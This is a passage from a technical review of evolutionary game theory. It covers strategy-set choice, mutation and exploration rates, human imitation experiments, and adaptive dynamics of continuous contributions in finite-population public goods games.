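Choosing which strategies to include is harder in repeated games, because a strategy can react to earlier moves. A common short list for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, two of which cooperate when they meet their own kind. García and Traulsen compared this list with the full set of eight strategies that react to the partner's last move. Cooperation still evolves in the larger set, but at a lower level. A strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which modellers would be unlikely to include in a short list, can become about as common as always defect.

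Analysing a complete list of strategies can also reveal cooperative ones that nobody had thought to include. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied players who decide in each round according to how many group members contributed in the last one. In a group of n, such a strategy needs one instruction for the first round and one for each number of contributors from 0 to n. This gives $2^{n+2}$ strategies, or 128 for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. Pinheiro and colleagues used the rare-mutation chain to calculate each strategy's long-run share, with N = 100, w = 1, r/n = 0.85 and games of 25 rounds on average. Players acted against their intention in 5% of decisions.

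For every group size from two to ten, the prevailing pattern was to contribute after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone defected, and to defect otherwise. Pinheiro and colleagues call this pattern all-or-none. In groups of two, it is the same as win-stay, lose-shift.

All-or-none does well because it recovers from mistakes. In a group of five, somebody errs in 23% of rounds. The reciprocators described in the section on weak selection contribute only if everyone else did, so the first error, after 4.4 rounds on average, ends their cooperation almost permanently. In an all-or-none group, everyone defects in the round after an error, and because that defection is unanimous, everyone then contributes again. With these error rates, such a group makes about 75% of its possible contributions.

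All-or-none also resists the drift towards unconditional cooperation that undermines punishers and tit-for-tat. If an error sets off defection, an unconditional cooperator keeps contributing, so the rounds never become unanimous and the all-or-none players keep defecting and profiting from those contributions. Against unconditional defectors, the strategy must still reach a critical share before selection favours it. Earlier work on repeated public goods games considered only players who contribute if at least some minimum number did so in the last round. This excluded all-or-none, which contributes after zero contributions but not after one.

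Listing every strategy becomes impossible when players have longer memories. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) instead measures the probability that a cooperative strategy, drawn at random from the whole strategy space, resists every possible non-cooperative invader in a population of size N. This probability rises with memory length and falls as groups grow. It indicates how easily evolution can find a stable form of cooperation, but it applies to infinitely repeated games and does not predict how common particular strategies will be.

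### Principles for choosing a set

García and Traulsen propose three principles. The first is to include all strategies of the same complexity. If a model lets contributors punish defectors, it should also let defectors punish contributors. The second is to describe the interaction in enough detail to determine which strategies are possible, as with the hunters and the loners. The third is to link the model to established empirical findings. They illustrate this with models where people help those with a good reputation. If everyone judges reputations by the same fixed rule, cooperation thrives. But experiments show that people use different rules, and when the rule can evolve along with the behaviour, which increases the number of strategies from four to 64, cooperation collapses.

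They consider the objection that a complete list of strategies includes behaviour that hardly occurs in reality. They reply that a rare strategy can still provide a route into or out of another one, as loners do, and that an explanation of why people punish free riders is stronger if it also explains why they seldom punish contributors. They think evolution should determine which strategies are relevant, and the analyst can then study a smaller set on paper. They accept small models but ask modellers to check them against an unbiased set.

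No list of strategies can be fully unbiased. In the nine-strategy set, contributors and defectors each have a 44% share at w = 0 and loners only 11%, because loners in that set have nothing else to decide. In the 24-strategy set, each action has a third, but only because loners can also punish. Whether a set is complete depends on how the game is described, so the second principle has to be applied before the first.

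Including every possible strategy does not always change results in the same direction. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) studied a two-player game with a costless signal before play, and expanded the set of strategies from four to all eight. Cooperation increased substantially when players interacted only with neighbours on a grid. In a well-mixed population, defection prevailed with either set, but the prevailing type of defector differed. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) found that players in a public goods game can come to coordinate their punishment even when every antisocial strategy is available, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits the stability of the result.

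### Which mutations can occur

Entering cooperators twice has the same effect as doubling the rate at which defectors mutate into cooperators. Let $\mu_{DC}$ be that rate and $\mu_{CD}$ the rate in the other direction. When mutations are rare,

$$\frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda_D} = \frac{\mu_{DC}}{\mu_{CD}}\cdot\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D},$$

and with exponential fitness cooperators are the more common type if

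$$\ln\frac{\mu_{DC}}{\mu_{CD}} > w\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left[u_D(i)-u_C(i)\right].$$

In their 2012 paper on the structure of mutations, García and Traulsen concluded that a suitable ratio of mutation rates can offset any payoff disadvantage, as long as the intensity of selection is finite, but the ratio may have to be extremely large. In the linear game with N = 100, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the payoff differences sum to 42, so defectors would have to mutate 1.5 times as often as cooperators at w = 0.01, 67 times as often at w = 0.1 and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ times as often at w = 1. Moderate differences in mutation rates therefore matter under weak selection, or between strategies that replace one another by drift.

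They also matter when one strategy acts as a gateway. García and Traulsen took the voluntary game with punishers and made loners slower to change, so that a loner mutates into any other type at ε times the usual rate. They interpret ε as caution about joining a risky enterprise, or as the number of genetic changes that social life requires. In the strong-selection limit, the balance equations of the previous section change in only one place. The population leaves the loner state at rate ε instead of 1, and the shares of cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers become proportional to

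$$1,\qquad 1,\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon},\qquad 1+\frac{N}{2}.$$

For N = 100:

| Relative rate at which loners change, ε | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers, % | 94 | 81 | 50 | 33 | 5 |
| Loners, % | 2 | 16 | 49 | 65 | 95 |

Loners become more common than punishers when ε falls below 2/(N + 2), about one fiftieth here. Punishers remain 51 times as common as cooperators at every ε, because caution among loners only lengthens the time before anybody plays. Loners have to be more cautious to outnumber punishers in larger populations, because punishers last longer there.

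For larger sets of strategies, García and Traulsen suggest a less arbitrary structure, in which each mutation changes one element of a strategy. In the 24-strategy game, a defector who punishes nobody can then mutate into only five other strategies instead of 23: a cooperator or a loner who punishes nobody, or a defector who punishes one of the three types. Contributors who fine defectors and loners who fine contributors remain common, but loners who punish nobody are now also among the most common strategies. In the strong-selection limit, their share rises from about 1% to roughly 12%. A defector who becomes a loner in one step keeps its punishment settings, so new loners usually lack the fines that would protect them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with eight strategies, always defect overtakes tit-for-tat at a much lower selection intensity under one-step mutations than under equal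 mutation rates.

### How rare is rare enough

Whether mutations are rare enough for the chain depends on how long a mutant takes to disappear or take over. That time is easy to calculate when only chance acts. As the section on weak selection noted, the descendants of one mutant pass through the state with i members 2(N − i)/N times on average. Each visit in the Moran process lasts $N^2/(2i(N-i))$ steps, so the population spends N/i steps there. The average life of a neutral lineage is therefore

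$$N\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{N-1}\right)\approx N\ln N$$

steps, or 518 for N = 100. Most lineages die young, and the few that take over need N(N − 1) steps on average, or 9,900.

The population is uniform most of the time if $\mu N\ln N$ is far below 1, and another mutation seldom interrupts a takeover if $\mu N^2$ is far below 1. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) uses the second condition, which requires μ to be well below 0.0001 in a population of 100. Pinheiro and colleagues say only that μ must be much smaller than 1/N. Selection usually shortens the time a mutant takes to die out or take over, so the looser condition is often enough. Neither condition is enough where two strategies can coexist stably.

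Rand and Nowak checked their 24-strategy results by simulating a population of 100 at two higher mutation rates:

| Average long-run share, % | Rare-mutation limit | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 34 | 33 | 34 |
| Defectors | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Loners | 37 | 37 | 39 |
| Players who fine contributors | 40 | 37 | 25 |
| Players who fine nobody | 8 | 9 | 32 |

The chain is still accurate at μ = 0.001, even though $\mu N^2$ is already 10. At μ = 0.01 it still predicts the level of cooperation but greatly overestimates the amount of punishment. Frequent mutation keeps some of every type in the population, so punishers have to impose fines more often, which lowers their payoff.

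### Frequent exploration

Genetic mutations are rare, but people who learn from one another also try things out. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* gives the expected direction of change for two strategies when a player explores with probability μ and otherwise imitates by the Fermi rule. Written for i cooperators, the probability of a rise minus that of a fall is

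$$(1-\mu)\,\frac{i}{N}\,\frac{N-i}{N-1}\tanh\!\left(\frac{w\delta}{2}\right)+\mu\left(1-\frac{2i}{N}\right).$$

The second term pulls the population towards equal numbers of each strategy. In the linear game with N = 100 and w = 0.1, the two terms balance at 28% cooperators when μ = 0.01, whereas the rare-mutation chain gives 1.5%. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues mention that about a fifth of players cooperate in compulsory experiments without punishment. Under strict imitation of higher earners, the formula gives the same share when μ is about 0.21.

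Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues studied how random exploration of strategies affects punishment. They kept the payoffs, group size and population size of the four-strategy model, and assumed that players who aren't exploring always copy a higher earner. When mutations are rare, defectors win the compulsory game with punishers. At an exploration rate of about 0.2, the large-population equations for this game have two stable mixtures, one mostly defectors and one mostly cooperators. At 0.5, the only stable mixture has cooperators as the most common type. Adding the option to stay out barely changes this.

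A defector gains 0.42 over a cooperator in this game but loses an average of 0.04 in fines for each punisher in the population, so defecting is no longer advantageous once there are eleven punishers among the 100 players. If players explore the three strategies at random at rate μ, at least a share μ/3 of them are punishers. Above a rate of about 0.32, exploration alone supplies enough punishers, and at lower rates imitation can supply some of the rest. Cooperators who do not punish then do best, because they benefit from punishment without bearing its cost. When mutations are rare, this free riding eventually destroys cooperation, but here exploration keeps introducing new punishers.

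The result reflects a bias in the strategy set. If players explored all eight combinations of contributing or defecting, fining contributors or not, and fining defectors or not, exploration would produce as many players who fine contributors as players who fine defectors. The fines would cancel, leaving defectors with their original advantage. Rand and Nowak studied the compulsory game with this full set in the rare-mutation limit and found that cooperation never wins and that defectors who fine contributors are the most common type.

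### How people change strategy

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured imitation and exploration directly. They put 400 first-semester biology students into 25 groups of 16 and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each, two defectors earned €0.10 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the computer reshuffled them every round. After each round the players could compare their own payoff with their neighbours'.

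In the groups with fixed neighbours, 38% of choices at the start departed from the rule of copying whoever had earned most, oneself included. This share fell by about 4% of its value per round, to 15% by the last. A player who picks at random between two options will match the rule half the time by chance, so Traulsen and colleagues put the share of random choices at twice these figures, 76% at the start and about 30% at the end. Simulations with these rates reproduced the decline of cooperation from its initial 70%. Contrary to theory, fixed neighbours did not help cooperation, because so much random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators.

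When all four neighbours had done the same as the player, there was nobody different to copy, so these cases give a cleaner measure of mutation. Defectors switched in 25% of 1,400 cases, and cooperators in 28% of only 45. Even the lowest of these estimates is far above the mutation rates of 0.0001 or 0.01 that modellers usually call rare.

For the remaining cases, Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi rule and obtained a selection intensity of 1.2, at which a player copies someone who earned one unit more 77% of the time. People therefore sometimes copy others who earn less, as the rule assumes. This intensity is too high to apply weak-selection results with confidence and too low to assume that players always copy the higher earner. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. When a neighbour with the other strategy had earned the same, the fitted curves give a switching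 probability of 66% for cooperators and 48% for defectors. Models normally use the same curve for both types.

These figures are for pairs of neighbours in a two-player game, and every change of action is counted as a change of strategy. A student who plays tit-for-tat, or who defects because the neighbours look easy to exploit, is therefore counted as an explorer. This makes the 25% an upper estimate of aimless experimentation. It is still the appropriate number for a model that includes only unconditional strategies, because such a model has to treat behaviour from any other strategy as noise.

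### What to report

A study of long-run shares should also report the shares at w = 0, which take only a few divisions to calculate. In the four-strategy model, the neutral share of contributors is 50% and the result is 86%, so selection raises their share considerably. In Rand and Nowak's full set, the neutral share is 33% and the average result is 34%, so selection on average adds almost nothing to cooperation, although it strongly favours some contributors over others.

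The study should also report results for a second, more complete strategy set and identify the feature of the situation that excludes each strategy it leaves out. A field researcher can check, for example, the claim that loners cannot see who contributed. If the two sets give different results, the author can remove the added strategies one at a time to look for the one responsible.

The report needs the matrix of mutation rates as well as the overall rate μ, with at least one alternative to equal rates if any strategy serves as a gateway. The range of μ should run from the rare-mutation limit to the rates that fit the application. The rare-mutation chain may be enough for genes, but for people the range should extend to at least 0.25, where the chain no longer applies and simulation is required. With N = 100, runs at μ = 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 would be enough to reveal the switch from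 defection to cooperation in the compulsory game with punishers, which calculations in the rare-mutation limit cannot show.

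## Contributions of any size: adaptive dynamics in a finite population

Every strategy so far either pays the full cost c or pays nothing. But many contributions vary in size. A yeast cell can release more or less of the enzyme that breaks down sugar, and a team member can put in any number of hours. Listing every amount as a separate strategy would make the rare-mutation chain unwieldy, so theorists treat the amount as a continuous trait, x, and work out which way it evolves.

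A player who contributes x receives a payoff of B(T) − C(x), where T is the group's total contribution, B(T) is the benefit to each member, and C(x) is the cost of contributing x. The linear game is the special case B(T) = rT/n and C(x) = x. When the functions are curved, the game is often called a continuous snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift, who each benefit from both drivers' shovelling.

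### The direction of change in an infinite population

Adaptive dynamics is the standard method for continuous traits. It assumes an infinite population in which mutations are rare and each changes the trait only slightly. Everyone contributes x when a mutant with a contribution of y appears. The mutant's invasion fitness is its payoff minus the residents' while it is still rare:

$$f_x(y) = B\big((n-1)x+y\big) - C(y) - \big[B(nx)-C(x)\big].$$

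Residents meet practically no mutants, so their payoff does not change. The slope of invasion fitness at y = x gives the direction of evolution:

$$g(x) = B'(nx) - C'(x).$$

If g is positive, a mutant that contributes slightly more than the residents replaces them, and the next mutant starts from the new level. If g is negative, contributions fall. In the linear game, g is r/n − 1 at every x, so contributions fall to zero whenever r is below n.

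Evolution can come to rest at a singular point, where g is zero. Take B(T) = 2T − 0.1T², C(x) = x and groups of five. The condition is then 2 − x = 1, so each player contributes 1 and earns 6.5. If they all contributed 1.8, they would each earn 8.1, the highest payoff possible with equal contributions. The social dilemma here is that players contribute too little, rather than nothing.

A singular point can be stable in two senses. It is *convergence stable* if evolution moves towards it from nearby, which requires g to fall as x rises, or nB″(nx) < C″(x). It is *evolutionarily stable* if no nearby mutant can invade once everyone contributes that amount, which requires B″(nx) < C″(x). Only the convergence condition multiplies B″ by n, because it considers a shift in the whole group's contribution, whereas a lone mutant changes only its own. In the example B″ is −0.2 and C″ is 0, so the point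 is stable in both senses.

### Splitting into high and low contributors

A population can evolve towards a singular point and then split into two types that move apart, a process called evolutionary branching. This can happen when nB″ < C″ < B″, which requires both B″ and C″ to be negative. Extra contributions must therefore bring diminishing returns, and each further unit must cost the contributor less than the one before. When the residents are at such a point, mutants that contribute slightly more or slightly less both do better than the residents.

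Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, found that initially uniform populations often evolve into a stable mixture of players who invest heavily and players who invest very little. Models with only cooperators and defectors assume these two types from the start.

Wakano and Iwasa (2013), in *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, use a version in which each of two players contributes between 0 and 1, with B(T) = 6T − 1.4T² and C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x². The singular point is 0.6. When the residents contribute 0.6, a mutant contributing 0.5 or 0.7 earns 0.002 more than they do. If the population contains two types, selection pushes them apart with a strength proportional to the distance between them, until one contributes 1 and the other nothing. The two types earn the same when 59% of players are contributors. Each player then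 earns 2.69, compared with 3.02 when all contributed 0.6. Hauert (2007) calls this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune", because such unequal contributions could cause conflict in human societies, which have notions of fairness.

### Using the fixation probability instead

In a finite population, adaptive dynamics replaces invasion fitness with the fixation probability of a mutant that contributes y among residents who contribute x. The slope of this probability with respect to y, evaluated at y = x, gives the direction in which contributions evolve.

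Let the mutants contribute x + h, with h small, and suppose there are i of them. Each extra contribution of h raises every group member's benefit by hB′(nx). Mutants and residents meet mutants as often, on average, as cooperators and defectors meet cooperators in the linear game, so the payoff gap takes the same form:

$$\delta = h\left[\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,B'(nx) - C'(x)\right] = h\,g_N(x).$$

The number of mutants cancels again, so for small differences in contribution any smooth game of this kind behaves like the linear game. The weak-selection formula for a constant gap then gives, for the Fermi rule or the Moran process with exponential fitness,

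$$\rho \approx \frac1N + \frac{w(N-1)}{2N}\,h\,g_N(x).$$

In the example, with N = 100, w = 0.1 and everyone contributing 0.5, a mutant that contributes 0.6 takes over with probability 0.012 and one that contributes 0.4 with probability 0.008. About two in five replacements lower the contribution, although selection favours raising it.

Wakano and Lehmann (2012), in *Evolutionary and convergence stability for continuous phenotypes in finite populations*, list three ways to judge whether a mutant has an advantage: its fitness while rare, its fixation probability compared with 1/N, and its long-run share when mutations between the two types are rare. For small $h$, the sign of $h\,g_N(x)$ determines the result of all three, except at a singular point, where this term is zero.

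### The finite-population resting point

Setting $g_N$ to zero gives the condition for a resting point, which Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, also derive:

$$\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,B'(nx) = C'(x).$$

The same extra factor raised the threshold for r in the game with fixed contributions. It appears in both cases because a contribution also helps the contributor's competitors. Taylor and colleagues credit Mark Schaffer with the underlying point, made in 1988, that in a finite population the strategy with the highest payoff need not have the highest payoff relative to others.

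In the example the condition becomes 2 − x = (N − 1)/(N − 5):

| Population size N | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting contribution | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Payoff per player | 1.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In a population of ten, a player at the resting point would gain a net 0.8 from each extra unit it contributed. Contributions still do not rise, because each extra unit would also give the other nine individuals an average of 0.8 each. In populations of nine or fewer, the condition has no positive solution and selection drives contributions to zero.

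Here the resting point is lower in a smaller population because it is attracting. If it is repelling, as in some of the games below, it is higher in a finite population than in an infinite one, so contributions must start from a higher level before selection raises them further.

Neill (2004) describes a similar result by Schaffer for the hawk–dove game, in which players either fight over a resource or give way. The stable strategy is to fight more often in a finite population than in an infinite one, and the difference disappears as the population grows.

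### The trait as a random walk

When mutations are rare, the population's common contribution changes in a jump whenever a mutant takes over. Champagnat and Lambert (2007), in *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics*, proved that this sequence of jumps approaches a random walk with a bias, called a diffusion, as the mutations become smaller. Their populations fluctuate in size, but the result is simpler when N is fixed. Suppose each newborn mutates with probability μ, and that a mutation changes the contribution by a random amount with mean 0 and variance σ². In N steps of the Moran process, about one generation, the contribution changes on average by

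$$\mu N\sigma^2\,\frac{d\rho}{dy}\bigg|_{y=x} = \frac{\mu\sigma^2 w(N-1)}{2}\,g_N(x),$$

and chance adds a variance of μσ². This variance doesn't depend on N. A larger population produces more mutants, but each is less likely to take over by chance, and the two effects cancel. The average movement does grow with N, so a large population follows the deterministic path closely.

In the long run, the time that the population spends near each contribution is proportional to

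$$\psi(x) \propto \exp\left(2N\int^x \frac{d\rho}{dy}\bigg|_{y=z}dz\right) = \exp\left(w(N-1)\int^x g_N(z)\,dz\right).$$

For the example, this is a normal distribution centred on the resting point, with variance 1/(w(N − n)). At w = 1 the standard deviation is 0.03 for N = 1,000, 0.10 for N = 100 and 0.45 for N = 10. In the population of ten, the standard deviation is more than twice the resting contribution of 0.20. Contributions cannot be negative, so the distribution has to be cut off at zero, which raises the average contribution to 0.44. The resting point alone is therefore a poor prediction for a small population, and the whole distribution should be reported.

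Wakano and Lehmann tested the distribution by simulating a two-player game whose resting point is 0.6 in an infinite population. The formula gives 0.445 for N = 8 and 0.599 for N = 1,000, and the simulated distributions closely matched the predicted ones at both sizes. The distribution was narrower under the Wright–Fisher process than under the Moran process, because the fixation probability responds about twice as strongly to a payoff difference.

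Such simulations have to be very long. With the mutation probability of 0.001 and the standard deviation of 0.003 that Wakano and Lehmann used, chance alone takes about a million generations to move the contribution by 0.1. Some of their runs lasted more than 10¹² generations.

### How drift delays or prevents branching

If one of two types always disappears before the next mutant arrives, the population never contains more than two types and cannot branch. Wakano and Lehmann proved that in this case convergence stability alone determines where the trait settles, so the population stays near a point that attracts it even if mutants can invade there. In their simulations of the branching game with N = 1,000 and rare, small mutations, the population did not branch in a million generations.

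Branching requires enough variation for several types to be present at once. Wakano and Iwasa followed the variance V of contributions around the singular point, under the Wright–Fisher process. It changes in one generation by approximately

$$\Delta V = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\theta V^2 - \frac{V}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu\sigma^2,$$

where θ measures how strongly selection favours individuals far from the average. It is the second derivative of a mutant's fitness, relative to the residents', and it is about 0.1 in their example. Selection increases the variance in proportion to V², drift reduces it in proportion to V, and mutation adds a constant amount.

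If V is small, mutation and drift balance at about Nμσ². If V is large enough, selection outweighs drift and the variance keeps growing, which Wakano and Iwasa interpret as the start of branching. The two regions are separated by an unstable value of V. It disappears, together with the stable one, when

$$4\mu\sigma^2(N-1)^2\theta > 1.$$

Above this threshold branching needs no help from chance. Below it, the variance first has to grow past the unstable value by chance, and the average wait rises exponentially as N falls. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the threshold is a population of about 790. Three sizes show the effect in simulations:

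- With 8,000 individuals, the population branched as soon as it reached the singular point.
- With 1,000, it stayed there for a time that varied greatly between runs, then branched.
- With 200, it did not branch. The variance has a stable value of 0.0008 at this size and would have to reach about 0.05, some sixty times as much, before selection took over.

The population of 1,000 is above the threshold, but chance still affected the timing, so the formula marks a gradual transition. The formula also explains why Wakano and Lehmann's population of 1,000 did not branch, since the much smaller mutations in their simulation raise the threshold to about 17,000 individuals.

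The condition depends on the mutation rate μ and the mutation size σ only through the product μσ². Wakano and Iwasa confirmed this by comparing two cases with the same product, one with a lower mutation rate and the other with a smaller mutation size. The waiting times were indistinguishable, although one population of 1,800 contained about 50 different types at a time and the other about 150.

The derivation assumes that contributions follow a normal distribution, but this stops being true once the population starts to split. It therefore predicts when branching begins but not whether both branches survive. Claessen and colleagues had earlier attributed delayed branching to both drift and the extinction of newly formed branches. *Evolutionary dynamics of a quantitative trait in a finite asexual population* (Débarre and Otto, 2016) extended the analysis to populations whose size depends on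 the trait and distinguished three kinds of behaviour below the threshold.

If one branch dies out after a population splits, the outcome can change permanently. *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* (Johnson, Altrock and Kimmel, 2021) models the evolution of both an individual's contribution and the size of the group in which it shares the good. Infinite-population theory predicts a split into generous contributors with very small groups and free riders with very large ones. In simulations with 200 individuals, some populations split and stayed split for five million generations, some split and then lost the free riders, and others never split.

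The free riders died out by chance. Their expected share stayed near 17%, but in a small population their actual number sometimes fell to zero. The remaining contributors were in groups so small that the good was practically private, and the population could not branch again. Small populations in this model therefore tend to end up with only contributors, though this has little to do with sharing.

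### When infinite-population conclusions carry over

At a singular point the first-order payoff gap is zero, so the outcome depends on the curvature of B and C. Molina and Earn expand the gap one step further. For i mutants that differ from the residents by h,

$$\delta(i) \approx \frac{h^2}{2}\left\{\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,B''\left[1+2(n-1)\frac{i-1}{N-2}\right]-C''\right\}.$$

The fraction (i − 1)/(N − 2) runs from 0 for a single mutant to 1 for a single remaining resident. The gap is linear in this fraction, so the averages from the section on weak selection apply: one third when a mutant is compared with the neutral benchmark, and one half when the two types are compared with each other. This puts the different definitions of stability on one scale. In a large population the resting point passes each test if kB″ is less than C″, with the following values of k:

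| What the test rules out | Fraction used | k | k for n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare mutant earning more than residents | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A mutant taking over more often than a neutral one | 1/3 | (2n + 1)/3 | 3.67 |
| A mutant being favoured over the resident type | 1/2 | n | 5 |
| Mutants earning more than residents at any frequency | 1 | 2n − 1 | 9 |

In a finite population, B″ must be multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1). The condition in the third row is convergence stability, and it agrees with Wakano and Lehmann's result for a wider class of games. They also found that the test in the second row depends slightly on the update rule in small populations, while the one in the third row does not, so they prefer the long-run share as a criterion. Nowak and colleagues' definition of stability combines the first two rows.

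With diminishing returns, B″ is negative, so kB″ falls as k rises, and a point that passes the first test passes all of them. If N is large enough for such a point to exist, analysing the infinite population is enough, except that the resting point shifts. The example with B(T) = 2T − 0.1T² has diminishing returns.

When returns are increasing, a contribution can be stable in an infinite population and still be replaced in a finite one, because mutants that do worse than residents while rare gain from one another once they are more common. Molina and Earn proved that for every population size there are games in which selection opposes the invasion of mutants arbitrarily similar to the residents but favours their fixation.

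In one of Molina and Earn's examples, B(T) = T², n = 5, N = 200, and the cost is 2x + 1.0093x². The resting point is a contribution of 0.257. When the residents contribute this amount, a single mutant earns slightly less than they do, but two or more mutants earn more. By the exact formula with w = 1, a mutant that contributes either 0.02 more or 0.02 less than the residents takes over with probability 0.0055, compared with 0.005 for a neutral mutant. Their simulations, with ten million runs for each mutant, also gave fixation probabilities above the neutral value.

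The table shows that this finding has limited importance in practice. Fixation can be favoured over the neutral benchmark only if C″ is below (2n + 1)/3 times B″. It is then also below nB″, so the point repels. In the example, if residents contribute slightly more than 0.257, selection favours contributing even more, and if they contribute slightly less, it favours contributing even less. A population that evolves in small steps would not settle at such a point. The result is relevant when something else put the population there, such as a rule that fixed everyone's contribution and was later abolished.

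A narrower problem remains when C″ lies between nB″ and (2n − 1)B″. The point then attracts and passes the first three tests, but mutants still earn more than residents once they are a large majority. Molina and Earn proved that some selection processes favour the mutants' fixation however large the population is. They consider this important because any particular selection process only approximates how real populations change. If C″ exceeds (2n − 1)B″, nearby mutants earn less than residents at every frequency, and no selection process in Molina and Earn's class can favour them in a sufficiently large population.

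## Populations that stay mixed, change size or face random payoffs

A fixation probability does not measure how long a takeover takes, and its formula assumes that population size is constant and that payoffs do not change from one round to the next. A correct fixation probability can therefore mislead, since cooperators can persist for a long time without taking over. In the game with diminishing returns from the section on weak selection, with n = 5, N = 100, c = 1, $r_1$ = 9 and $r_n$ = 4, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at w = 1 under the Fermi rule. But half of all lone cooperators leave descendants who grow to about 38% of the population, and the mixture then lasts for hundreds of millions of steps.

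### Fixation times

Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derived the average duration of a successful takeover for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. Let $P_i = \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_i$ be the running product from the formula for $\rho_C$, and $\phi_i$ the chance that i cooperators take over. Their result is equivalent to

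$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{\phi_i\,(1-\phi_i)}{\rho_C\,P_i\,T_i^+}.$$

Each term is the average time that a successful run spends with i cooperators. In the neutral Moran process every term equals N, which gives the N(N − 1) steps mentioned earlier.

Successful takeovers last equally long on average whether the mutant is a cooperator or a defector, even when one succeeds far more often. In the linear game with N = 100, r = 3 and w = 0.1, a lone defector takes over more than 67 times as often as a lone cooperator. Antal and Scheuring explain the equal durations by noting that every run from one cooperator to a population of cooperators, read backwards, is a run of the same length from one defector to a population of defectors. The probabilities of the two runs differ by a factor that is the same for every such pair.

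For two-player games, they also found that t grows like N ln N, slower than the neutral N², if at least one uniform population is stable under the replicator equation. This includes games in which mutants must first cross a barrier. The few lineages that cross it do so quickly. If each strategy does better than the other when rare, t grows exponentially with N.

Under weak selection, what matters is how the payoff gap changes as cooperators spread. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, studied games with a gap of the form δ(i) = ui + v. For the Fermi rule, their approximation for a successful takeover is

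$$t \approx 2N(N-1)\left[1 - \frac{u\,w\,(N^2+N-6)}{36}\right].$$

The constant v drops out. In the linear game u is zero, so a small advantage makes takeovers more frequent but not faster. In the earlier game with increasing returns, u is 0.035, and at w = 0.01 successful takeovers take about 10% less time than neutral ones. With diminishing returns, u is −0.020, and successful takeovers take about 5% longer than neutral ones. If a strategy's advantage shrinks as it spreads, it can take longer to win than a neutral one, even if it earns more than its rival in every mixture.

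### Mixtures that outlast mutation

The slowdown is small at w = 0.01 but enormous at w = 1. The table shows how long the mixture in the game with diminishing returns lasts, under the Fermi rule, before one strategy disappears:

| Population size N | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until uniform, w = 1 | 1 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Steps until uniform, chance alone | 3,400 | 13,500 | 54,000 |

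The population loses its cooperators only by moving against selection from 38 cooperators to none. The payoff gaps on that path add up to 13.9, and the waiting time is proportional to $e^{13.9w}$. Reaching 100 cooperators means moving against gaps that add up to 36.9, so the population almost always ends up with only defectors. In a large population, the smaller sum is 0.16N, so the time grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}\,e^{0.16wN}$.

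Selection maintains a mixture if a lone cooperator earns more than the defectors around it and a lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it. A modeller can check this before computing any fixation probability. The modeller then adds up the payoff gaps on each side of the mixture and multiplies the smaller sum by w. At w = 0.1 the result in the example is only 1.4, so the population drifts out of the mixture almost as easily as if payoffs did not matter.

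The rare-mutation chain fails when mixtures last longer than the wait for the next mutant (see the section on several strategies). In the example with N = 100 and w = 1, if μ = 1/N² = 0.0001, a population of defectors takes about 20,000 steps to produce a cooperator whose lineage survives, and the mixture then lasts 300 million steps. The population is therefore mixed more than 99.9% of the time. The chain is a fair description of this example only when μ is well below 6 × 10⁻⁹.

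Hauert and McAvoy found the same pattern when they computed the long-run distribution for games with n = 8 and an average multiplication factor of 5. They varied the selection intensity from 0.01 to 100 and the mutation rate from 1/N to 1/N³. Under weak selection, mutation rates below 1/N² were enough to make the population uniform. Under strong selection with steeply diminishing returns, the population stayed mixed even at 1/N³, because fixation times became "astronomical".

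The alternative is the full stationary distribution, with a long-run share $\lambda_i$ for each number i of cooperators. With two strategies this takes hardly more work than a fixation probability. Suppose that with probability μ a step consists of a random individual switching strategy. The chances of a rise and a fall are then

$$Q_i^+ = (1-\mu)\,T_i^+ + \mu\,\frac{N-i}{N},\qquad Q_i^- = (1-\mu)\,T_i^- + \mu\,\frac{i}{N}.$$

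In the long run the population moves from i to i + 1 cooperators as often as it moves back, so

$$\lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i\,\frac{Q_i^+}{Q_{i+1}^-}.$$

A program starts from $\lambda_0 = 1$, applies this rule N times and divides each value by the total, adding logarithms to avoid overflow. Hauert and McAvoy ran into numerical problems in which their results depended on the initial distribution, which should not affect the long-run shares. This rule needs no initial distribution.

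### A game of collective risk

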